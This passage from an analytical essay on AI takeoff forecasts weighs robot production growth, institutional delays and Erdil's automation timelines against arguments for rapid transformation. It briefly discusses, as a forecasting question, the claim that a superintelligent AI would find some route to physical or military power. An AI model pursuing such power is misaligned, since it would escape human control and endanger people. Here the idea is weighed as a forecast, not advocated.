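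Current output is around 17,000 humanoids a year. If it doubled every year for a decade, it would reach about 17 million a year, still small compared with a world workforce of more than three billion. Yearly doubling would eventually transform the economy, but the low starting point would delay that by years. Reducers are a good example of the bottlenecks in McNerney and colleagues' model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider advanced AI transformative, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit society's transformation more than the pace of progress in AI's abilities. They reject the idea that superintelligence would simply remove this limit. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, relays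 their example of medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat these limits as permanent and want institutions to reform. A trial that follows patients for five years will always take five years, but regulators could accept earlier signs of success or let more trials run at once. In the three-component example, such reforms would reduce the 30% that research can't speed up, which is the only way to shorten the wait once research is very fast.

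The picture telephone and videotex support Kapoor and colleagues, since in both cases customers took years to adopt technology that already worked. But a takeoff may not need many customers. A company that builds robots for its own mines and factories needs permits, land and money, but it doesn't have to persuade millions of households to change their habits. Organizational limits are therefore a stronger argument against AI quickly transforming hospitals and schools than against a rapid build-up of industrial or military power.

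### Later dates for full automation

The economic researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait overall. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett had argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research.

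Erdil's dates are consistent with METR's finding. A forecaster can accept that AI has doubled the pace of progress at one company and still expect full automation to take 14 years, because automation also requires robots, factories and power. His median is close to the result of the three-component example with unlimited research speed, but only by coincidence, because the example's 20-year waits are invented.

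### Which forecasts inherit the weakness

The forecast that AI will rapidly improve its own software mostly avoids the weakness of forecasts that require many breakthroughs, because it needs only a few advances and the same factor drives them. It could still fail if a single idea is missing or there are too few chips for experiments, and the record of multi-breakthrough forecasts is a poor guide to how likely either problem is.

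Part of the record on convergence applies to forecasts of robot factories doubling every year. Robots, mines and chip factories all exist, so the closest precedents are attempts to combine working technologies, which often stalled because they cost too much. AI could quickly lower the cost of design and management, but a shortage of a single part could still delay the whole expansion.

A dated forecast of atomically precise manufacturing faces nearly all of the difficulty of predicting convergence, because several components are still missing and at least one may be impossible. Faster research helps, but anyone who expects the technology within weeks of superintelligence has to assume that experiments and construction account for almost none of the wait. The broader claim that a superintelligent AI would find some route to physical power avoids this problem, but it is much harder to check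 because it specifies no technology or date.

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance of delay by listing many possible bottlenecks. If ten bottlenecks each had an independent 20% chance of delaying takeoff by a decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be 89%, and higher for a longer list. But the risks wouldn't be independent, because the same AI would be working on all ten, and there would be ways around some of them. A list of bottlenecks is convincing only if its author can explain, for each one, why faster research wouldn't remove it.

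Growth in robot production could provide an early test. If production still doubles only every three years well after AI has taken over most AI research, then the delays that research can't shorten are long, and forecasters should push back their dates for a rapid physical takeoff.
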